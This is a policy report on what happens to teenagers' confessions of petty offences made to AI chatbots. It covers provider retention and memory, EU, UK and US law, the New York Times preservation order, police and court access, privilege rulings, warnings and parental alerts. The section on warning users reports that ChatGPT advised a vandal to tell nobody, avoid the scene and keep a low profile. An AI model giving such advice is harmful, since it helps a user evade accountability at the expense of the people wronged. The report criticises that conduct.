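The log preserves the user's exact words. A memory is the model's paraphrase, so a sentence about a sister's shoplifting could become a note that the user steals. A flag can remain after the words that caused it are gone, which makes a false alarm hard to correct. Training data normally has no name attached, but nobody can remove one conversation from a trained model.

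### How long providers keep chats

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A 13-year-old who never clears the history will still have message A in it at 18. A deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) also allows the company to keep banned content and accounts with no fixed time limit.

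Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when the company's systems flag a chat as a breach of policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A score from a 17-year-old's chat could therefore last until the user was 24, five years after Anthropic had deleted the text that would explain it. If the user allows training, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy of the chat for up to five years.

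Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never. But if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes the original, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

| Service | Date of rules | Ordinary chat | Temporary chat | Flagged or reviewed chat |
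|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | June 2026 | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer after a ban, with no fixed limit |
| Claude | Undated help page | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Not used for training | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Gemini | June and August 2026 | 18 months by default | 72 hours | Up to 3 years after human review |

When Snap launched the My AI assistant on Snapchat in 2023, it told users that it would keep what they wrote to My AI until they deleted it. The many teenagers who use Snapchat could assume otherwise, because its ordinary messages disappear by default.

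Temporary chats mainly protect users from people at home, because they leave nothing in the history for a parent or sibling to find. The provider still keeps a copy for a while, and its safety checks still apply.

### What the assistant remembers

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. OpenAI keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while the details ChatGPT draws from past chats can change over time. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it. To remove the admission completely, the user has to delete both the chat and the memory, and OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for another 30 days. A temporary chat creates no memories.

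Memory can be useful after an admission. If the writer of C decides to stop stealing, an assistant that remembers the plan for getting out of Saturday's trip can ask how it went. In A, a reminder is more likely to embarrass the user, so the assistant shouldn't mention the theft again unless the user does. It also shouldn't promise to forget, since asking it to forget something doesn't delete the original chat.

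OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time. Turning memory off does not turn off this safety context, so users who do so may wrongly assume that nothing carries over. OpenAI is concerned with distress and danger, so a stolen lipstick alone shouldn't lead to a summary, but a user's comment that they "feel sick about it" might if their later messages became darker.

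### What the law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits any of these records that can identify someone. Britain has kept a similar law. A company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a rule called data minimisation, and only for as long as the purpose requires. Letting the user reread a chat is an obvious purpose for keeping it. Anthropic can justify keeping scores for a long time as a way to catch repeat abuse, which is a good reason when someone asks about weapons but a weak one when someone admits to stealing a lipstick.

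Users can also demand that a company erase their data. The GDPR specifically gives this right over data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent, even if the child has since grown up. The right has exceptions, including one for data that a company needs for legal claims.

Article 10 is stricter about data on "criminal convictions and offences". A private company may process such data only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Whether message A counts is less clear, because nobody has charged the writer with anything. An admission is an allegation against oneself, so the message probably counts in Britain, where the Data Protection Act 2018 extends the category to "the alleged commission of offences by the data subject".

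The GDPR has no such clause. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that information about a prosecution counts as criminal-offence data even if the trial never established the offence. A conviction is not needed, but that case still involved legal proceedings. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, the court justified the extra protection partly by the stigma such data can bring, and an admission of theft can bring the same stigma. But if every admission counted, every email service in Europe would be holding criminal-offence data without knowing it.

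On one workable reading, the sentence in the log is ordinary data until the provider starts sorting people by it. A label such as "admits shoplifting" would then fall under Article 10. This reading isn't settled law. Message B may fall outside Article 10 on any reading, since drinking at a private party in England isn't an offence.

The UK children's code, a set of standards from the data protection regulator, has applied in full since September 2021 to online services that under-18s are likely to use. Providers should keep only the minimum data needed for the parts of the service a child is knowingly using, and should set privacy to high by default. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account. Keeping chat history indefinitely is hard to justify under the code unless the provider can show that children want their old chats.

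American federal law protects fewer young people. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13, and only on services that are directed at them or whose operators actually know their age. The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies may now keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose they collected it for, and never indefinitely. They must also publish a written retention policy with a timetable for deletion.

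OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT and says it will investigate reports of such users and delete their data where appropriate. COPPA protects a 12-year-old who writes message A and passes for 15 only if the company learns the child's real age, and it does not protect 15-year-olds.

### When a court suspended deletion

Courts can override a provider's deletion rules, as one did with OpenAI's in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems. Other publishers later joined the case, and the plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence.

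In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users had chosen deletion and that privacy laws in many countries gave them that choice. By May it still had not said whether it would set those chats aside voluntarily. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where privacy law might require deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

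According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not to Enterprise or Edu accounts. A teenager who deleted an admission from a personal account that spring might have thought it was gone, while OpenAI kept it in a separate store.

Within days, Wang declined to reconsider the order. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to narrow it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. On that reasoning, a court may take more interest in a chat because the user deleted it.

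The two sides then negotiated an end to the order. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). OpenAI had to keep most of the data it had already preserved, but the agreement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October OpenAI said it still held limited data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. The April data presumably includes chats that were still within their 30-day retention period when the court issued the order in May.

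The publishers and OpenAI also fought over which chats the publishers could read. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In July 2025 they asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later proposed to run a search and produce only the chats that involved the publishers, but Wang refused. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, and OpenAI complied. The chats in the sample dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order.

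Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and an existing protective order were enough to protect them. He also distinguished users from people whose phones had been tapped because, as quoted in the National Law Review, users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. The writer of A also submitted their message voluntarily, but did so to get advice about a lipstick.

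In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chat logs from before it introduced a filter against copying (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". By July the publishers were asking for sanctions, and one of their lawyers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

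According to the summary of the filing in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats. By that count, OpenAI handed over more than 800,000 chats for each instance of copying. If one chat in 100,000 mentioned a petty offence (again a made-up rate), the sample contained 200 admissions that had nothing to do with the case. Removing names probably makes message A harmless, since thousands of people could have written that one sentence. It works less well for a long confession that describes a particular shop, school and group of friends.

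Police can delay deletion too. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) holds a user's data for 90 days after a valid preservation request in the United States, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. This can give investigators time to get a warrant.

### Keeping more or keeping less

Some risks become visible only over time. One question about shop tags might be for a school project, but that is hard to believe of five questions in two months, with a mention of "the usual Saturday". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes OpenAI making this general point about its more capable models. The argument is stronger for planned violence, where missing a pattern could lead to someone's death.

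Records also let people hold a provider to account. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone, which became central to their lawsuit against OpenAI. If an assistant told a 13-year-old with a hangover to take aspirin, the log may be the only proof. The need for proof is a good reason to let families and users keep a copy, but a weaker reason for the provider to keep one after the user has deleted it.

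A company can look for patterns without having staff read everything. OpenAI has been testing a system for business customers called Private Safety Processing, designed to connect related interactions without giving OpenAI staff access to the stored content. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, and the customer can keep the data on its own systems or hold the encryption keys. OpenAI could in principle build something similar for teenagers, who need privacy at least as much as business customers do, although someone would still have to read the text before taking any serious action.

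A pattern of petty offences is also a weaker predictor of later offending than it seems. Moffitt reported that even a first arrest does not predict who will become a career offender. A provider with three mentions of shoplifting on file would not know whether the user would still be shoplifting at 25.

Every stored admission can also leak. Hackers stole the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 patients received demands for money to keep their therapy notes private. A database of teenagers' admissions could be used for the same kind of blackmail, and a flag that sorted the admissions by offence would make that easier.

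A record of the admission may also be reused in ways the user didn't expect. A provider can make sincere promises about how it will use the record and later face a court order, a new owner or a change of policy. For example, the newspaper publishers' copyright case could include a conversation in which someone told ChatGPT in 2023 about a theft.

Many legal systems limit how long an offence committed in youth can affect someone. Sealing closes a record to most people, while expungement usually destroys it. In California, courts generally seal a juvenile case once the young person satisfactorily completes probation, and the law then treats the arrest as if it never happened. Germany keeps youth court measures in a separate register and normally removes the entries when the person turns 24. In England, criminal record checks for jobs have not automatically disclosed youth cautions since November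 2020, though the police still keep the record.

A provider may therefore keep an unproved admission for longer than a state keeps a proven offence on file. A court order sealing a theft record wouldn't normally reach the chat provider either, so a 17-year-old could have a sealed court file but still have a full confession stored in ChatGPT. But employers can't search a provider's logs, and users can delete a chat in seconds without a judge's approval. An unread log is closer to a diary than to a criminal record, unless someone hacks it, demands it in court or opens it on the user's tablet.

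These considerations favour letting users control the ordinary log and deleting it by default after a set time, at least for under-18s. Google's 18 months would be a start. Nothing in A or B justifies a mark on the account. C could justify a flag for the request about tags, if the flag expires within months and records the request for help without labelling the user a thief.

### One year of message A

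Suppose a 16-year-old in Leeds sends message A to ChatGPT on 1 March, in an ordinary chat with memory and training switched on. OpenAI saves the message, the time and her IP address with her account. The classifiers probably don't flag it. ChatGPT may save a memory that she took a lipstick and regrets it. OpenAI may also make a de-identified copy for training later, but she can't know when.

In June, sitting next to her mother, she uses the family tablet to ask ChatGPT for ideas for her mother's birthday present. It suggests make-up, "since you've been wanting to put things right about that lipstick". Such a clumsy reply may never happen, but it would take only a saved memory and poor judgement by the assistant.

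She deletes the chat on 1 September. It disappears from her history immediately, and OpenAI should remove it from its systems by 1 October. The memory remains because she doesn't know it is separate from the chat. She finds and deletes it in November, but the log of that deletion may last into December.

By the following 1 March, the chat and the memory should both be gone. OpenAI may still have a de-identified training copy and a model trained on it. That model is very unlikely to repeat her sentence, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

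If she had never deleted anything, as is probably true of most teenagers, the whole conversation would still be saved under her name. With the default settings, Gemini would keep it for another six months. If she had used a temporary chat in ChatGPT, OpenAI would normally have deleted its copy by the end of March, but she couldn't have reread the advice about paying the shop.

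## When police and courts obtain the conversation

An admission can reach a court from the user's phone, laptop or any browser logged in to the account, or from the provider's servers. For a petty offence, the phone is a much more likely source than the provider, because an officer can read an unlocked phone in minutes but needs a warrant from a judge to get the same text from OpenAI.

### From the user's phone

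Since *Riley v. California* (2014), American police have generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. They don't need one if the owner agrees, and they don't have to explain that the owner may refuse. A court can later decide that a frightened 15-year-old did not really consent, but the police will already have read the chats.

Other people can also give access to the conversation. A parent who owns the family tablet can often agree to a search of it, though it is less clear whether a parent can agree to a search of a teenager's own locked phone. Staff at American public schools need only reasonable suspicion to search a pupil's belongings. The Supreme Court set that standard in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), which began when a teacher caught a 14-year-old smoking in the school toilets.

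An officer who opens the app won't find a chat that the user has deleted, though the provider may still have it.

### Ryan Schaefer and the 17 cars

In the early hours of 28 August 2025, Ryan Schaefer, a 19-year-old student, left a party drunk and damaged 17 cars in a car park at Missouri State University, breaking windscreens, mirrors and wipers. About ten minutes after he stopped, he opened ChatGPT and talked to it for an hour. The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT* quotes him asking "qill I go to jail" and reports that he described smashing the windscreens of strangers' cars. He also wrote "I got away w it last year", which looks like an admission to an earlier offence he had no need to mention.

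The police took a month to reach him. Photos of the suspect circulated on campus, and according to the radio station 97X, a witness identified Schaefer and said he had admitted smashing a windscreen on his walk home. Schaefer denied involvement when police questioned him on 29 September. Slashdot's *Cops* (2025) quotes the website The Smoking Gun, and reports that he conceded a resemblance after officers showed him surveillance footage, and agreed to a search of his iPhone. 97X says officers seized the phone, along with his shoes. Both accounts may be right, since police can take a phone first and get permission to search it afterwards.

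The search turned up the chat and the phone's location history. Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn’t His Lawyer So Much As It’s Evidence* reports that the location data put the phone near the car park at 2:49 a.m. and near Schaefer's apartment at 4:04. His shoes matched prints on several of the cars.

Cuthbertson's *Oversharing with AI* probably overstates the role of Schaefer's confession to ChatGPT in saying that it eventually led to the charges. The police found the chat only because they already suspected Schaefer, and they had the footage and the witness before they opened his phone. The chat did help show that he damaged the cars knowingly, as the charge required.

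Schaefer pleaded guilty to felony property damage. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports a sentence of five years' probation and 200 hours of community service, with a ban on alcohol during the probation and a curfew from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. No jury considered the chat, so we don't know whether prosecutors could have won without it.

This was more serious than a petty offence, since repairs to a single Honda Accord came to nearly $2,500 and the charge carried up to four years in prison. But consent to a phone search works the same way when the offence is stealing a lipstick. For example, a store detective calls the police, an officer asks to see the phone, and a 16-year-old who wants to seem helpful unlocks it.

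### From the provider

If police don't have the phone, or can't unlock it, they can seek the conversation from the provider. The main American law on such requests is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email in mind. How well it fits chatbots is unsettled, but OpenAI and Anthropic both cite it when they explain how they handle requests.

The rules depend on whether the police want content or non-content data. Content is what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. Non-content data is information about the account, such as the user's name, email address and payment details.

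| Tool | Who approves it | What police must show | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | No judge | Nothing to a court | Nothing yet, but the provider keeps the data |
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or grand jury | Relevance to an investigation | Basic account details |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | More detailed account records |
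| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | The conversations |

The Act would let police obtain some older messages without a warrant. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that obtaining email this way violated the Constitution. OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a warrant or its equivalent for any content.

Suppose police in Ohio suspect a 17-year-old girl of stealing from a shop, and a friend tells them that the girl confessed to ChatGPT. An officer can immediately ask OpenAI to preserve her data, then use a subpoena to confirm that the account is hers. To read the confession, the officer has to persuade a judge that the account probably contains evidence of the theft, and the friend's story might be enough. OpenAI supplies only what the warrant specifies, but a warrant for a month of chats also covers everything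 else she discussed with ChatGPT that month.

No general rule reserves warrants for serious crimes. What protects a shoplifter is mostly that the officer has better things to do.

OpenAI's policy also makes broad searches difficult. A request must unambiguously identify the account and specify the period and kind of data. Police therefore need a suspect, or at least an account, before they ask, and can't request data on every user who mentioned a stolen lipstick in March.

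OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids it. The company may also withhold notice in exceptional cases, such as an emergency or an account that someone has hijacked. If a court has imposed secrecy, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires. Early notice gives the user time to find a lawyer and object. It is worth less to a 15-year-old, who may not know any lawyers and may hide the email from the only people who could pay for one. (The policy also has an exception for emergencies that threaten life or serious injury, which doesn't cover cosmetics.)

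Police outside the United States face more paperwork. OpenAI's American company serves British users, and it may accept a foreign order that is binding in the country that issued it and consistent with American law. Otherwise, it sends the police through a treaty or a similar channel between governments. OpenAI Ireland handles requests about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It requires Irish police to get an order from a judge and normally expects other countries' police to go through the Irish authorities, which a detective in Hamburg probably wouldn't do over a stolen lipstick.

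Private litigants, such as a parent in a custody dispute, can also request conversations. Under rules that OpenAI (2026) published in April, they must serve a subpoena or order through a Californian court, and OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything where it legally and appropriately can. It may refuse if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the user's own copy of the chats from the other side in the lawsuit. Anthropic similarly wants government agencies to send their requests directly to the customer where possible.

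### Proving who typed it

Prosecutors who have the text still have to show that the defendant wrote it. That was easy with Schaefer, whose own phone held both the chat and a record of his movements, but it would be harder with a tablet that three children share. If prosecutors can show authorship, the hearsay rule won't keep the admission out, because American courts allow a defendant's own statements as evidence against them.

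Courts in many American states won't convict someone on an out-of-court confession without independent evidence that a crime took place. Message A doesn't mention a shop or brand, so a prosecutor would have to find a shop that had lost a lipstick that week, and few shops would know whether they had.

Prompts that admit nothing can also cause trouble. Cuthbertson reports that an affidavit against a man accused of starting the Palisades fire in California mentioned that he had asked ChatGPT for images of a burning city. A suspicious reader may take a picture like that, or a short story about a shoplifter, as a sign of what someone was planning, even though neither is a confession.

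### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. In the table, the number in brackets is how many led to disclosure. For the first half of 2026, the table gives only the requests that OpenAI received.

| Company and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
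| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that requests for content nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and that requests for non-content data almost tripled. Compared with OpenAI's 2024 figures, the total for all three types of request grew elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than the number of users.

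The totals are still very small. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts, or roughly one in ten million. Anthropic received two content requests covering eight accounts and seven preservation requests covering 29. As of its July update, Anthropic's (2026) transparency page did not yet have a report for the first half of the year.

Neither company breaks its figures down by offence or by age, so we can't tell whether any of the 84 accounts belonged to a shoplifter. Both companies report secret national security requests separately, in broad ranges. The counts also leave out chats that police read by searching a phone, as they did with Schaefer's iPhone. The true number of chats that end up as evidence is therefore certainly higher than the totals in these tables, but we don't know by how much.

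### Why the chats are not privileged

The warrant rules limit how police can get a conversation from a provider. Privilege separately keeps certain communications, such as a client's letter to a lawyer, out of evidence even if police find them in a lawful search. No privilege covers what someone confides to a chatbot.

The leading American decision concerns Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target, he used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence. FBI agents then searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, so here too the chats came from the user's belongings and not from the provider.

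Heppner's lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, found that the documents failed at least two of these requirements and perhaps all three. Claude is not a lawyer, which the judge thought was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found the purpose of the chats harder to decide. Heppner had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers, but they hadn't told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might have counted as something like the lawyers' agent.

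Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make Heppner's documents privileged. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, he had given up the privilege in that information. A teenager who pastes their lawyer's email into an assistant to ask what it means could lose the privilege in the same way.

The reasoning about privacy policies seems too broad. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages to the authorities, and people who email their lawyers don't lose privilege because of it. But the result doesn't depend on this reasoning, since a chatbot isn't a lawyer.

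Other courts have protected users' work with AI under a related rule, the work product doctrine, which covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. Rakoff refused this protection as well, because Heppner had not acted on his lawyers' instructions. On the day he announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman representing herself could keep her work with ChatGPT from her opponent. The court found that using ChatGPT didn't forfeit the protection, because it is a tool and not a person. In March 2026 a court in Colorado ruled similarly in *Morgan v. V2X*, though it made the plaintiff name the AI tool he had used. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) describes all three decisions.

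Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) treats the rulings as conflicting. Schwinger's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* (2026) suggests that the facts of the first two cases may explain much of the difference, which seems right. Warner and Morgan were civil litigants acting as their own lawyers, while Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers but worked without them. None of this helps the writer of A, who wasn't preparing for a lawsuit when she wrote about the lipstick.

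### The case for an AI privilege

In a podcast interview in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and that a court could force OpenAI to produce what they had told it. He called this "very screwed up" and argued that the law should change to make talking to an AI as private as talking to a therapist.

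The best support for this is the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which protected therapy conversations. The Court said that without a privilege, patients would say much less and would not make incriminating remarks in the first place, so courts would gain little evidence by refusing one.

That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, because people already confess to them without any privilege. Schaefer did so for an hour, and only a quarter of the American adults in DuckDuckGo's survey knew that the authorities can subpoena chats. An AI privilege would therefore deprive the courts of evidence they now get. But more users will presumably hold back as they hear about private chats being revealed in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) cites a Washington Post report on the growing number of Americans this has happened to.

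A more basic objection is that privilege belongs to relationships between people. Rakoff quotes the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A regulator can't discipline Claude by striking it off a register. A law could answer this objection by putting the duties on the provider, forbidding it to use confessions for training or advertising and punishing it for leaks. In the interview, Altman proposed the protection without mentioning these duties.

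Above the Law objects to a legal privilege for conversations with AI because society wants people to be candid with lawyers and therapists, but should want them to be less candid with bots. A privilege might persuade a teenager that the assistant is as good as a counsellor. The worry is fair, but the 15-year-old who tells ChatGPT about the beer often has no counsellor to tell instead.

Privilege could also hide what a chatbot said from people with good reason to know. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to unseal the conversations of the teenager behind a school shooting in British Columbia. Victims and their families are suing OpenAI, which had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act to keep the logs secret. The judge allowed only narrow redactions, such as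 advice on making weapons. OpenAI has its own interest in secrecy here, as it did when it fought the New York Times over stored chats, so there is reason to be wary when it asks for privacy on users' behalf.

The exceptions to existing privileges would distinguish between the three messages fairly well. Privilege does not cover a client's request for a lawyer's help with a future crime, so under the same rule message A could be privileged and message C could not.

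A narrower law might be enough for petty offences. Most American states already protect under-age drinkers from some penalties if they call for medical help, because legislators care more about saving a teenager's life than securing a conviction. A state could similarly bar prosecutors from using what an under-18 user told an assistant about drinking or a first small theft. Prosecutors could still use chats as evidence in fraud and murder cases, and the law would not limit what a school or parent could do after reading the chat.

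### Should the assistant warn the user?

If a user starts to confess, the assistant could point out that other people may be able to obtain the conversation, or it could just answer.

Honesty is a reason to warn the user that the conversation may not stay private. A sympathetic reply to a confession suggests that it will, and many users already believe this, but the provider knows that it may not. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued in August that a woman suing it had consented to disclosure, because its terms expressly tell users that it may pass their prompts to third parties. If the company relies on that notice in court, it can hardly claim that the information doesn't matter to a 15-year-old.

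The main argument against a warning is that it would silence people who need help. The writer of B might close the app before reading about the friend who won't wake up. Ford's doctor promised confidentiality along with mentioning the exceptions. An assistant that mentioned only the police would give the exceptions without the promise, and nobody seems to have tested how that affects teenagers.

A warning can also mislead. OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts in six months, so it is true but very unlikely that the police might get this chat. Telling the writer of A that they might would frighten her more without leaving her better informed. It is more likely that someone at home will pick up the tablet and see the chat.

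An assistant can also appear to help a user get away with an offence, as ChatGPT did in the Schaefer transcript. It told him plainly that smashing windscreens was serious and, according to the police statement, urged him to seek help. But the full 30-page transcript, which became public in September 2026, shows that it also advised him, under the heading "damage control", to tell nobody, stay away from the scene and keep a low profile. It warned him that "Every message is proof if someone grabs it", and the police later read the messages he was typing. The Smoking Gun's verdict, reposted in *Chat GPT gives tips on how to get away with college vandalism* (Mark, 2026), was that the program had acted as "a digital accomplice after the fact".

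Some of the advice on that list was correct. ChatGPT told Schaefer that he didn't have to explain himself if the police knocked, and any defence lawyer would have said the same. American police have to give much the same warning before they question someone in custody. The assistant has no such duty, since it can't detain anyone, but the comparison shows that telling people their words may be used against them isn't the same as helping them escape. Advice to avoid the scene is different, because its only use is to make an arrest less likely. Advice to "delete this chat" is different too, because destroying evidence to obstruct an investigation is itself a crime, and a teenager who followed that advice could turn a small offence into a worse one.

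A warning also has to come early enough to be useful. Message A is a single sentence, and OpenAI has stored it before the assistant can reply, so a warning would protect nothing unless the assistant went on to ask which shop it was. It doesn't need to ask, because the reply about posting the money works without a name. In Schaefer's case, however, a warning after his first message would have come before almost all of the 30 pages. The owners of the 17 cars might have objected to such a warning, but the police would still have had the footage, the witness and the shoe prints.

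On balance the assistant shouldn't volunteer a warning for A or B. It should do so when the user mentions police, a court or a lawyer, or is about to describe something serious in detail, because the chance that somebody will want the chat is then real. If a user writes that the police have been to their school and asks whether they can talk about what they did, a good reply might be:

> You can talk to me, but this isn't private the way talking to a lawyer is. The chat is saved, and the police or a court can sometimes get it. I'd suggest speaking to a lawyer before you go into what happened, and asking an adult you trust to help you find one. If you're scared, we can talk about that now.

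This tells the user how the service works and where to get proper advice, without affecting the evidence. It would be just as suitable for someone who had committed no offence. If a user asks directly whether anyone else can read the chat, the assistant should say yes, however small the offence.

The reply to C needs no warning that chats can become evidence. Its writer plans to steal again next weekend, and the warning would mostly teach the group to keep plans off their phones.

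The provider could avoid much of the difficulty by showing a short notice at the start of every chat, at least on accounts it treats as belonging to teenagers. Users would see it before typing anything, so it wouldn't single out someone who had just confessed. The notice could first mention that family members might read the chat on a shared tablet, then that police might obtain it.

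## Telling parents or schools

The mother in message B can find her child's chat on a family tablet without the provider's help. If the provider sends her an alert, it decides what she learns and when. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Character.AI and Snap all let parents see or control some of their children's AI use. None describes alerting parents to shoplifting, drinking or other petty offences.

### What triggers an alert from ChatGPT

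OpenAI sends alerts only to a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Either side can end the link at any time, but ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives three reasons for an alert:

- Self-harm: trained reviewers identify a serious concern.
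- Disordered eating: trained reviewers identify behaviour that could signal a health problem.
- Violence: OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

OpenAI's alerts to parents first covered self-harm. In *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), its September announcement of parental controls, the company promised to contact parents about signs of "acute distress". It accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and preferred that to staying silent. In July 2026 it extended the alerts to bans for violence, and specified that fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger should not trigger one.

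The eating-disorder alerts were part of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the alerts did not start until 10 September. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that OpenAI applies to accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. These apply without a parent's involvement, but parents get alerts only if they have linked their account to their teenager's.

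Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, who said that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour of the teenager's message. Its help page, however, allows for a different review process for alerts about deactivated accounts.

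The parent receives an email, text message or push notification that briefly describes the type of concern and gives some advice. It does not include the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't give parents a transcript on request. The link ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18.

Messages A and B fit none of the three triggers. Message C might lead OpenAI to close the account, but OpenAI still wouldn't notify the parents, because the ban would be for shoplifting rather than violence.

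### What other companies show parents

Meta's system is the closest to OpenAI's. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) introduced alerts about suicide and self-harm for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. Staff review every flagged chat first and alert the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. That is easy to defend when a missed warning could mean a death, but harder to defend for a minor theft, where a missed warning might mean a shop loses the price of a lipstick.

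Meta also shows supervising parents which topics a teenager has asked its assistant about in the past seven days. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, parents see up to ten broad topics but no messages or replies, and the teenager can see the same list. Message B would probably appear as "Health and Well-being", which covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. Meta displays all of these sub-topics whichever one the teenager asked about, so the mother couldn't tell whether the question was about a hangover or a sprained ankle. If it was about an ankle, a nervous parent could wrongly infer substance use.

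Message A might appear under "Lifestyle", which includes beauty, or under "Business and Shopping", though shoplifting fits that label poorly. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that parents see the topic even if the assistant didn't answer, so C would probably appear on the list too.

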